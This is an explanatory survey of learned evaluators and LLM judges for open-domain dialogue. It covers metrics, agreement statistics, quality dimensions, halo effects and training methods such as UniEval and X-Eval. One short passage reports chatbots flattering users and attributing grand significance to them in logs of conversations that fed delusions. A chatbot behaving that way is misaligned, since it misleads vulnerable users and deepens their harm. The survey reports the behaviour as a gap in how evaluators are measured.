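# Learned evaluators of open-domain dialogue that give ratings with written explanations

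## What does an evaluator of open-ended conversation do?

An evaluator of open-domain dialogue is a model that reads a conversation and judges its quality. Open-domain dialogue is conversation with no fixed task, such as small talk, advice or chat about a film, so there is no outcome to check, such as whether the chatbot booked the right flight. The evaluator normally gives a rating, often from 1 to 5, and many recent evaluators add a short written explanation of the rating. Chatbot developers use evaluators mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. A team can pay a panel to read conversations from a finished chatbot, but it can hardly do so for every trial version.

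*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) gives a typical example. A speaker called Yasmine tells her wife that she feels anxious about work and doubts she can find a new job that pays as much as her current one. Her wife asks why. Yasmine answers that she may lack the skills to find a job that pays as much, adds that her current job is secure but does not pay well, and then mentions the economy and repeats that she may not find one that pays as much. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the evaluator, listed two faults in this last turn, a contradiction about the pay and a needless repetition. It rated the turn 2 out of 5, explaining that both faults hurt coherence.

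The evaluator judges the last turn as a reply to the dialogue history, which is everything before it. From the score of 2 alone, a developer couldn't tell whether the problem was grammar, manners or logic. The explanation narrows that down and gives readers specific criticisms they can dispute. Here, the criticism that the reply is contradictory is weaker than the criticism that it is repetitive, because a job can pay badly and still pay more than any other job on offer.

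Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, write the general task as a function f(c, r, g) → s, where c is the history, r is the reply, g is a reference (a model answer that a person wrote for the same history) and s is the score. An evaluator that uses only c and r is reference-free. The Yasmine judgement is reference-free and includes an explanation as well as a score.

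It is also a turn-level judgement, since it concerns one reply given what came before. A dialogue-level judgement concerns the whole conversation, and the two can produce opposite rankings. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, had crowdworkers judge 124 conversations both ways. Single replies from Meena, a Google chatbot of the time, averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall impression, compared with 3.85 for replies written by people, but whole conversations averaged 4.11 for Meena and 4.60 for people. Meena wrote attractive sentences but fell behind on variety and depth of topic, qualities that no single reply can show. A turn-level evaluator's scores can be pooled into a score for the conversation, as *DynaEval* (2021) did for several older methods, but the pooled score still leaves out any quality that the separate scores didn't measure.

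### Why counting shared words fails

Before evaluators learned from data, researchers used metrics from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, is based on P_n, the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes a weighted geometric mean of P_1 through P_N, where N is usually 4, and multiplies it by a penalty for replies that are too short.

Suppose someone writes that her sister is coming to dinner on Friday and that she has no idea what to cook. The reference reply is "You could make lasagne the night before." The reply "Does she like curry?" is sensible, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. The reply "You could make lasagne the night after" would have her cook after the dinner is over, but it matches six of seven words and five of six word pairs. Its BLEU score, computed on single words and word pairs, is √(6/7 × 5/6),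 or about 0.85.

Comparing a response with a reference works less well for conversation than for translation, because a sentence has fairly few good translations, whereas a remark has a great many good replies. Using several references per history helps somewhat, but no one can collect enough to cover every good reply. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that BLEU also ignores the conversation history. Two replies may be interchangeable after one question but not after another, yet the word overlap between them is the same in both cases.

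In word matching, precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low unless both are high. F1 can still be misleading. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) describes a "chatbot" that always returned the ten most common tokens of a dataset, beginning with a full stop and "i". It scored an F1 of 25.6, which was 3.6 points higher than a neural network trained to converse.

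### How to measure agreement with people

Researchers usually test an evaluator by collecting human ratings for a set of replies and measuring how closely the evaluator's scores rise and fall with them. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the scores' ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

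Suppose people rank five replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an evaluator ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, swapping two pairs of neighbours. Ignoring sign, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is each reply's difference in rank and n is the number of replies. Here it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, compared with a maximum of 1 for identical rankings.

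The Spearman and Pearson coefficients can differ. If people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an evaluator rates them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, the Spearman coefficient is 1 but the Pearson coefficient is about 0.75. Neither coefficient reflects a constant error, so an evaluator that rates every reply exactly one point too high has a correlation of 1 on both.

How people gave their ratings also matters. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), an LLM judge (a general-purpose large language model prompted to act as an evaluator, without special training) rated chatbots on empathy, and for one chatbot its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the mean human scores. This near-perfect figure deserves little weight, because the five annotators could see the judge's scores as they worked and the pilot had only 59 rated turns across nine chatbots.

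For yes-or-no marks, such as whether a reply contains a contradiction, researchers more often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share two judges would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. If a person marks ten of 100 replies as contradictory and an evaluator marks four, three of them among the person's ten, the two agree on 92 replies. Chance alone would give 86.8, so kappa is only 0.39. An evaluator that marked nothing would agree with the person on 90 replies and have a kappa of 0.

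In the same count, three of the evaluator's four marks are right, so its precision on faults is 0.75. It found three of the ten contradictions, so its recall is 0.30, and its F1 is 0.43. Mendonça and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 in models such as Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, which were mostly right when they named a fault but missed many faults.

People also disagree with one another to some extent, which limits what an evaluator's score can mean. When annotators in the same work checked GPT-4's fault-finding on 200 replies, they accepted 86% of its findings on average, but the mean kappa between them was 0.359. Two annotators who each accepted 86% of findings at random would agree about three times in four, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

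Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so Mehri and Eskenazi reported correlations between their annotators instead. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Current work on LLM judges uses both forms of kappa. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that operate software tools, reports a kappa of 0.68 between the judge and people on whether the task succeeded, and a weighted kappa of 0.53 over five aspects of dialogue quality. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which covers conversations with coding assistants, reports 0.70 on naturalness and 0.51 on coherence, which requires the judge to follow the logic of an entire dialogue.

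A judge's agreement with human graders rises when it has a written checklist. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) graded spoken replies against such checklists, and OpenAI's o4 Mini reached a kappa of 0.873 with human graders and a macro F1 of 0.937. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 values for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) measured how poorly BLEU and related word-overlap scores match human ratings of replies. On casual Twitter exchanges, the best of these scores, BLEU with word pairs, had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no score's correlation differed reliably from zero. When the human judges were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

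### From ADEM to evaluators that explain

The natural response was to train a model on human ratings directly. Lowe and colleagues did so in 2017 with ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model. They gathered 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from three chatbot programs and from people, and had crowdworkers rate each from 1 to 5. A recurrent neural network, which reads text word by word and carries a running summary forward, turned the history, the reference and the reply into vectors c, g and r. The score was

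(cᵀMr + gᵀNr − α)/β

where M and N are matrices that ADEM learned from the ratings, and α and β are constants that bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. A reply scores well if its vector, after these transformations, lies close to those of the history and the reference. Training reduced the squared gap between ADEM's score and the human one.

On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with human scores, compared with 0.120 for BLEU with word pairs. When scores were averaged by source, the correlation was 0.954, but there were only four sources, and a random ranking of four items is perfect one time in 24. In a harder test, ADEM was trained without one source and tested only on that source, and the mean correlation fell to 0.130. This result matters more because developers want to judge chatbots that did not exist when the evaluator was trained.

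Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, then tested whether bad replies could score well on ADEM. On Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher, ADEM's scores averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Reversing the word order left the average at 2.75, and jumbling the words moved it to 2.73. Repeating the conversation history as the reply raised it to 3.03. The stock phrase "fantastic! how are you?", used for every conversation, scored higher than the real reply in 86.93% of cases. Sai and colleagues also searched a large collection of tweets for replies that ADEM rated highly, and people gave the top choices an average of 1.9.

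The training objective is part of the cause. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so when the right score is uncertain, a prediction near the middle is the safest. Ryan Lowe, ADEM's lead author, described another cause in a retrospective on the website ML Retrospectives. The crowdworkers who supplied the human replies had kept them short to save time, and ADEM had learned to give short replies higher scores. In a small check by an outside student, short irrelevant replies averaged 3.5, the same as short relevant ones. Lowe also disclosed that ADEM's scores had shown no correlation with human judgement on the data from the 2016 study of BLEU, a result missing from the original paper. On a personal web page, Lowe advises against using ADEM.

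By 2020 researchers were dropping both the reference and most of the human ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi built USR on RoBERTa, a language model that predicts hidden words, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations. USR hides each word of a reply in turn and measures how probable the true word is, as a sign of natural phrasing. Another part of USR learns to tell the real next reply from one drawn at random. A bland answer such as "sure" appears among both real and random replies, so it tends to score near 0.5, while a reply that fits only this conversation scores higher.

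USR combines these parts using a regression fitted to human ratings, so it still needs some human labels. Its Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.42 on one set of conversations and 0.47 on another, compared with 0.34 and 0.25 for the best word-overlap score. On the second set, the part that picks out real replies did slightly better alone, at 0.48.

Their other method, FED, needs no training on ratings. It uses DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, and measures how likely DialoGPT is to follow a reply with praise or with a complaint. The remarks used to measure interest include "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring." The score adds up the log-probabilities of the favourable remarks and subtracts those of the unfavourable ones. Mehri and Eskenazi found Spearman correlations with overall quality of 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations.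 No version had a correlation above 0.12 for consistency. They give the plausible explanation that people on Reddit often call a post dull but seldom remark that a speaker has contradicted an earlier turn, so DialoGPT had few such remarks to learn from.

Dozens of such methods followed. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) reviewed them after a 2021 workshop. They judged that the methods covered few qualities, generalised poorly and did not correlate strongly with human ratings.

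LLM judges changed the field because one model could assess any quality described in its prompt and explain its reasons. How well they agree with people still depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of human experts on 89.3% of sampled cases from spoken conversations, while the experts matched one another on 77 to 88%. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), judgments by the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 correlated with people's at only 0.34 for the intention behind everyday replies and 0.35 for their style, though that test had just 50 samples.

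Large judges cost more to run than small ones and are often available only through a company's interface, which is one reason to train smaller evaluators that also explain their ratings. The common method is distillation, in which a strong model, the teacher, writes ratings and explanations for many conversations and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. The smaller model tends to learn the teacher's mistakes as well as its skill. Mendonça and colleagues trained their evaluators this way, with GPT-4 as the teacher.

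Other evaluators learn from preference data, which are records of which of two replies, conversations or evaluations someone judged better. People can make these comparisons without agreeing on what a score of 3 means, but the records don't show whether both options were good or both were bad. Prompted judges can give scores or make comparisons. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) had the same models score single conversations from 0 to 10 and pick the more successful of two.

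## Which qualities of a conversation are rated, and can they be told apart?

A quality dimension is one aspect of a conversation that people or evaluators rate separately, such as coherence or empathy. Separate ratings help a developer only if one can differ from another. For example, a pleasant chatbot that often gets facts wrong should score high on pleasantness and low on accuracy.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she moved to Lisbon last week for a job, knows nobody there, and that her cat has been hiding under the bed since they arrived. Good and bad replies to this message show what each dimension covers.

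Fluency is correct grammar and natural phrasing. "Cats often hide after a move" is fluent, while "Cat is often hide when moving of house" can be understood but is not fluent.

A reply is relevant if it addresses what the user is talking about. "Is she coming out to eat?" is relevant, while "A football team has eleven players" is fluent and true but irrelevant.

Coherence means that the reply follows logically from the conversation and that its own statements fit together logically. "New smells unsettle cats, so keep her in one room at first" is coherent. "She's hiding, so she already feels at home" is on topic, but its conclusion doesn't follow.

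Consistency is narrower and means not contradicting anything already established by the chatbot, the user or a persona (a short description of the character the chatbot is supposed to play). "How is your cat today?" is consistent with all three. "How is your dog settling in?" contradicts the user. "My own cat did the same" contradicts the chatbot's own words if it wrote earlier that it had no pets. A chatbot playing a third-grader contradicts its persona if it mentions a promotion at work.

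A reply can match the persona and still be incoherent. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, describe a chatbot whose character had just introduced himself as an electrician in Texas. In its next reply, he said he was a recluse who built robots and was trying to be his own body double. Those details came almost straight from the persona but had nothing to do with the conversation so far.

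Engagement means giving the other person a reason to go on talking. For example, "What's the new job? Colleagues may be the quickest way to meet people" does this, unlike "OK".

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that nearly everyone shares. For example, the reply "Put her food and litter tray near the bed" shows common sense, while "Leave the front door open so she can explore the city" lacks it.

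Empathy means noticing the user's feelings and reacting suitably. "A new city with nobody to call can be lonely" is empathetic, and "You should have made friends before you moved" is not.

Knowledge use covers whether a reply offers facts beyond everyday knowledge and whether those facts are correct. For example, "Tram 28 runs through the old Alfama district and would make a good first outing" is a good reply on this dimension, while "Tram 28 will take you to Porto in ten minutes" is a bad one because it is false.

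### Judging facts without a source

Knowledge use combines two qualities that are judged on different evidence. Groundedness is whether a text supplied with the conversation, such as a tram timetable, supports the reply. An evaluator can check this by comparing the reply with the text. Factual accuracy is whether the reply is true. A reply copied from an out-of-date timetable can be grounded but false.

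Groundedness can't be rated without a source text, but an evaluator can still judge whether the reply contains any specific information. It can also compare the reply with facts it learned in training. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) used the second approach. Its label "non-factual" covers information that is objectively false or contradicts publicly verifiable facts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applied the label without a source to consult.

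This works for the claim about Porto because many texts give the distance between the two cities, but it can't work for a claim that the tram is running this week. It is also unreliable for obscure facts, where the evaluator may have learned the same mistake as the chatbot. Someone has to look up both kinds of claims, even when the evaluator finds no error.

### Five ways of dividing up quality

Researchers have divided the qualities of a conversation in different ways. Mehri and Eskenazi asked crowdworkers about eighteen qualities when they built the test data for FED. UniEval, introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), scores dialogue on five. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, a set of sixteen yes-or-no labels for human annotators. Mendonça and colleagues drew on ABC-Eval for the list of faults that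 GPT-4 looked for in SODA-EVAL. MTDEval, an evaluator trained on comparisons by several LLM judges, covers ten dimensions defined in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

| Scheme | Unit judged | Form of judgement | Qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED | Single reply | No, somewhat, yes | Interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct, semantically appropriate, understandable, fluent |
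| FED | Whole conversation | No, somewhat, yes | Coherent, recovers from errors, consistent, diverse, deep on topics, likeable, understanding, flexible, informative, inquisitive |
| UniEval | Single reply | Numerical score | Naturalness, coherence, engagingness, groundedness, understandability |
| ABC-Eval | Single reply | Yes or no | Faults: uninterpretable, antisocial, lacks empathy, contradicts common sense, contradicts facts, contradicts itself, contradicts partner, redundant, ignores partner, irrelevant. Other behaviour: empathetic, uses facts, follows up, switches topic, states a preference, shares life information |
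| SODA-EVAL | Single reply | Yes or no, then a rating from 1 to 5 | Coherence, common sense, unsupported assumption, repetition, engagement, antisocial, fluency, gender pronoun, non-textual, other |
| MTDEval | Whole conversation | Better, worse or equal in a pair | Accuracy, logicality, conversationality, relevance, personalization, creativity, interactivity, emotionality, informativeness, safety |

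Papers categorize the same faults differently, and the categories within one paper can overlap. ABC-Eval has one label for a chatbot that contradicts itself and another for one that contradicts its partner. SODA-EVAL counts both as coherence faults, along with ignoring earlier information. MTDEval's instructions to judges mention contradictions under both accuracy and logicality, so a judge who follows them will lower two scores for one mistake.

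Such overlap also makes it hard to tell which qualities matter most. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts people's overall impression of a reply from its ratings on eight qualities. They turned the weights w_i into shares with the softmax formula, exp(w_i)/Σ exp(w_j), under which eight equally weighted qualities would get 12.5% each. Relevance got 18.1%, interest 16.2% and engagement only 7.5%. Engagement's low share is weak evidence that people care little about it, because interesting replies are usually engaging, and when two ratings carry much the same information, a regression can assign most of the weight to either one.

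### Graded ratings or issue labels

An issue label marks whether a given fault is present. Finch and colleagues tested whether such labels work better than graded ratings. In their study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots that the team had selected in late 2021, including Blender2 and Emora. Paid annotators then rated each reply from 1 to 5, rated whole conversations on the same scale, chose the better of two conversations, and applied the sixteen ABC-Eval labels to each reply. Annotators who applied the labels first practised on three specially written conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they did well on the third.

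A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Agreement was higher for most of the labels than for most of the ratings and comparisons, though the practice sessions may partly explain this. Labels were also often better at distinguishing chatbots. Among the six possible pairs of the four chatbots, the self-contradiction label showed a statistically significant difference in five, while ratings of each reply's consistency showed a significant difference in two. Ratings did better for relevance, showing significant differences in three pairs, compared with two for each of the two matching labels.

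A label rate can also be converted into a number of errors per conversation, which an average common-sense rating of 3.6 cannot. Finch and colleagues found violations of common sense in about 15–20% of the chatbots' replies. In a conversation of 30 messages, 15 of them from the chatbot, a user would see two or three such errors.

Labels don't record how severe a fault is. A chatbot that forgets whether the user prefers tea or coffee gets the same label as one that asks how her husband is just after she has said he is dead. A list of faults also misses much of what makes a conversation good, since a reply of "OK" avoids nearly all of them. ABC-Eval partly makes up for this with labels for welcome behaviour, such as showing empathy or following up on what the user said. Agreement is also hard to estimate for rare faults. The four chatbots were so seldom offensive that the annotators' agreement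 on the antisocial label is very uncertain.

Labelling every reply with the labels that Finch and colleagues kept after their tests took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 minutes for rating every reply and 2.8 for rating the whole conversation. They recommend rating the whole conversation to measure overall quality and labelling replies to find particular weaknesses. SODA-EVAL also combines labels with a rating, as in the Yasmine example.

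The study also compared the labels with the overall scores that the students gave their own conversations. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors of a low score, and faults of empathy, relevance and consistency also mattered. Knowledge use was a poor predictor, but that result comes from chat with no set topic, where a wrong fact may go unnoticed or do no harm. It shouldn't be assumed to hold when a user asks about a medicine.

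### How the faults have changed

Many of the criteria in older rating schemes concern fluency and relevance, which early chatbots often lacked. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argued in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that rating these two qualities no longer shows what modern chatbots get wrong.

The evidence in SODA-EVAL comes from a close reading of 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Mendonça and colleagues compare their counts with figures they derived from the chatbots of Finch and colleagues, all built before 2022.

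| Issue | GPT-3.5 dialogues in SODA | Chatbots from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other, such as engagement or empathy | 6% | 13% |

By these figures, irrelevant replies had almost disappeared, while contradictions were as common as before. The readers found only one irrelevant reply and one small typing error in the GPT-3.5 dialogues. Typical faults were subtler. For example, one speaker announced a move abroad and then said that the two friends would still be close together, and another revealed a surprise party.

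The fall in irrelevance is likely real, but its size is uncertain, and the drop from 48% to 0% is probably too steep. Finch and colleagues themselves report that 10–20% of replies were irrelevant, depending on the chatbot, and that about 10% ignored the user. Even if no reply had both faults, the total is at most 30%, so the 48% must have been counted differently. The GPT-3.5 dialogues were also an easier test, because GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines in one pass and so had little chance to misunderstand either of them.

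GPT-4's labels for the full SODA-EVAL collection show a similar pattern on a larger scale. GPT-4 found no issue in 74.6% of the 122,648 replies. The most common faults were in coherence (6.9%) and engagement (6.5%). Most of the engagement faults were vague replies such as "sure", which many people would accept in casual conversation.

In the *MEDAL* study, language models played users in conversations with eight open-weight chatbots from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Phi-3.5 families, all released in 2024. GPT-4.1 then checked 35,927 dialogues in six languages for eight kinds of fault. False information was the one fault that was still a problem for the stronger chatbots, and the best of them gave false information in 2.7% of its dialogues.

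That figure can't be compared directly with the older ones, because it counts dialogues and ABC-Eval counts replies. Blender2 made factual errors in fewer than 1% of its replies, but if the rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent, about 14% of conversations with 15 chatbot replies would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Simulated users are also gentler than real ones, and Mendonça and colleagues note that they seldom object to a bad reply. They also say that the eight chatbots in their study don't represent the best of the time. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), GPT-4.1 played the user and produced too much repetition and redundancy, but almost none of eight other lapses, such as misunderstandings and contradictions.

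Studies from 2026 point to faults that none of the five schemes lists separately, such as needless length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) used prompts for which a short answer is best and found a slight tendency for newer models to write more than necessary (a correlation of 0.21), though models differed widely. *NC-Bench* (2026) tested whether models, mostly small open ones, recognise that an exchange is over. In 81% of their failures, they kept elaborating.

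The rating schemes can also miss flattery, since a flattering reply can be fluent, relevant and consistent, and an evaluator might well reward it for warmth. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. These are extreme cases, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

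### Are the dimensions measured separately?

An evaluator can give ten scores without assessing ten qualities separately. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, while studying how Pythia, a family of open language models, learns to converse. They fine-tuned models of five sizes on three sets of conversations and scored the replies before and after, using UniEval, GPT-4 and Themis, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B that writes a short review with each rating.

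Themis rated context maintenance, interestingness, knowledge use and naturalness, and these four scores correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.93. GPT-4 rated turn-taking, recognition of the user's intention, the logical links between statements, and what words such as "it" refer to. Its four scores correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.99. Correlations between Themis's scores and GPT-4's were only moderate, mostly around 0.65 or lower. The scores thus depended more on the model that gave them than on the quality they were supposed to measure.

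UniEval's scores were less uniform. Naturalness and understandability scores had a correlation of 0.99, but naturalness and coherence scores had a correlation of only 0.35. The model's inputs help explain the difference. For both naturalness and understandability, the input is the reply and a question, and only the question's wording changes. For coherence, the input also includes the user's prompt.

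Chen and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be high because fine-tuning improves every aspect of conversation at once. Mixing weak and strong models can produce such correlations even if each quality is measured perfectly separately. Suppose half the replies come from weak models that average 1.2 on both interest and knowledge, and half from strong models that average 4.2 on both. Within each half, the two qualities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.75. Over all the replies, the covariance is 1.5² = 2.25 and each variance is 2.25 + 0.75² = 2.81, which gives a correlation of 0.80. This is close to the lowest figure for Themis, but GPT-4's 0.99 is harder to explain this way.

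The other explanation is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or a strong impression of one quality, affects the ratings of the others. Psychologists described it in human raters a century ago. GPT-4 gave all four ratings in response to a single prompt, which makes the effect more likely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) followed advice based on the psychological research and had its LLM judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests. But separate requests don't guarantee independent ratings, since Themis rated each dimension separately and its scores were still correlated.

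To measure a halo, researchers have to remove the correlation that really exists between the qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this for school essays by correlating only the part of each score that a statistical model had not predicted. The correlations between the judges' scores for different traits were 0.48 to 0.79 before this step and averaged 0.26 after it, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Much of the raw correlation was genuine, but some halo remained. The human raters' figures ran from near zero to 0.59, depending on how the model was fitted, so the study does not firmly establish whether people or LLM judges show more halo.

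Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used another method and included dialogue. They took replies with the same human score on one dimension and split them into two halves. One half had similar human scores on the other dimensions, and the other half had very different ones, as a dull reply full of accurate facts would. A judge that rates only the dimension in question should agree with people equally well on both halves. If the other qualities affect its ratings, it should agree less on the second half. The gap between its correlations with human scores on the two halves measures the size of this effect.

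On 360 replies from Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about topics such as sport and film, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had an average gap of 0.09, and the gap was statistically significant for one of the four dimensions. The smaller open model Ministral 14B had an average gap of 0.17, and its gap was significant for all four. Chance alone produces some gap because the measure counts a difference in favour of either half, so GPT-5.4 mini's result is weak evidence of a leak in dialogue. On news summaries, GPT-5.4 mini's gap was 0.20 and significant for all four dimensions.

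Telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions did not help in dialogue. The average gap grew slightly for all three models that Li and Chaturvedi tested. It worked better to have the model delete any remark about another dimension from its written reasoning and then rate the reply again. For Qwen3-32B, this took several extra steps and cut the gap only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.085.

If four such scores rise together, a developer should therefore count little more than one improvement, unless other evidence separates them. Judges do sometimes distinguish between qualities. In an example from Tang and colleagues, five LLM judges compared two conversations about summer, and all five preferred the first overall. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the second more logical, and GPT-4o rated the two equal on every dimension except creativity.

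The ABC-Eval study suggests that how the rating work is divided matters for people too. When annotators rated a whole conversation on eight qualities in one sitting, each rating added little to the others in predicting the conversation's overall quality. Issue labels and ratings of single replies added more. Finch and colleagues see this as a weakness of judging whole conversations, but the division of work could also explain it. They split both the reply ratings and the labels into separate tasks, so different people usually judged the different qualities, and one annotator's general impression could not affect every rating.

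## How is one evaluator trained on many text-generation tasks?

Human ratings of conversations are scarce. *xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) pooled eighteen public English collections, which together had 14,930 rated replies and 8,691 rated conversations. The collections cover different qualities, so there are far fewer ratings for any one quality. To get enough training data, researchers borrow from other tasks, such as judging summaries or answering questions about a text, and write programs that turn ordinary conversations into good and bad examples. Borrowing works only if practice on one task improves a model's performance on another, which is called transfer.

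### From a question to a score

UniEval, the evaluator from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, is a fine-tuned version of T5, a Google language model that reads text and writes text. UniEval's developers turned each quality dimension into a yes-or-no question. To rate coherence, for example, UniEval takes the reply, the history and the question "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?" The score is

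s = P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its answer. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The remaining probability of 0.2 belongs to other words and has no effect. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 0.75, although other words would then share the remaining 0.92.

Engagingness is an exception. UniEval scores each sentence of the reply and adds up the scores, on the grounds that an engaging reply contains many interesting facts. A reply with two sentences that score 0.5 each therefore beats a one-sentence reply that scores 0.9, so the method favours long replies.

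Training has two stages. The first uses 185,523 yes-or-no questions from related tasks, none of which concerns the quality of a reply. Nearly half come from natural language inference and similar tasks, where the model judges whether a claim follows from a text or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Another 60,000 are about whether a sentence is the opening of a given news article. The rest are general questions about a passage and questions about whether a sentence is acceptable English.

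In the second stage, the model learns the dimensions themselves from made-up examples. There are 30,000 for each dimension, half good and half bad, and no one rated any of them. The good examples are mostly real replies from Topical-Chat. The developers made the bad ones with a different rule for each dimension:

- For naturalness, a program repeats, deletes or shuffles a few words of a real reply.
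- For coherence, it substitutes a reply from another conversation.
- For engagingness, DialoGPT writes a reply after seeing only one sentence, which tends to make the reply dull.
- For groundedness, a bad example is a sentence from the facts supplied with another conversation. A good example is a reworded sentence from the right facts.

Such labels are sometimes wrong. A reply like "That's great, tell me more" may happen to fit the conversation it is placed in, but the program still labels it incoherent.

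The developers first tried teaching the model all the dimensions at once, but performance on some of them got worse, an effect known as negative transfer. They then taught coherence, naturalness, groundedness and engagingness, in that order. At each step they mixed in 20% of the data from earlier dimensions so that the model would not forget them.

A user can ask UniEval about a new dimension by changing the question. Its scores for understandability, which was not part of its training, had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings of Topical-Chat replies, compared with 0.327 for USR. This is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because Chen and colleagues found that UniEval's scores for understandability were almost identical to its scores for naturalness, which was part of its training.

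### Reusing human judgements

UniEval learned to judge dialogue quality without any human ratings. *X-Eval* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead drew on ten existing datasets covering dialogue, summaries and texts written from structured data. It built 65 tasks covering 27 dimensions of quality, used 32 tasks and 14 dimensions for training, and kept the rest for testing. Not all of the 55,602 training examples are human judgements, because those for naturalness, engagingness and groundedness in dialogue come from UniEval's synthetic data.

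X-Eval uses instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on tasks that each come with written instructions, so that it learns to follow instructions for new tasks too. Each instruction describes the task, defines the dimension and explains what to output. Liu and colleagues also turned each human rating into several exercises. In one example, someone who wants a one-bedroom apartment gets the reply "I think I have just a right one for you", which people had rated 0.67 out of 1 for relevance. The model may have to score this reply as 0 or 1, judge whether it is relevant, choose between it and an unrelated remark, or rank it among three replies.

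X-Eval's second round of training adds ratings of the same text on other dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call auxiliary aspects. During training, these are the correct ratings, written out as sentences. When X-Eval rates a new reply, it produces them itself. It picks the dimension whose definition is most similar to that of the requested one, answers a yes-or-no question about it, and adds the answer to its input as a sentence. It then rates the requested dimension.

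X-Eval's extra step makes one rating depend on another by design, much like a halo effect. This may improve agreement with people, whose own ratings are related, but it also makes the scores less independent. The benefit at rating time was small, with the mean Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat rising from 0.600 without the step to 0.605 with it. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct human ratings for the other dimension, the correlation rose to 0.664, so X-Eval's own errors prevented most of the possible gain.

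FLAMe applies the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research and arranged them into 102 tasks. For example, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence yields one task for each. They excluded judgements written by models such as GPT-4 because of possible errors and legal problems. Preparing each dataset took three to four hours, partly because many were poorly documented and the team had to ask the original researchers what the labels meant.

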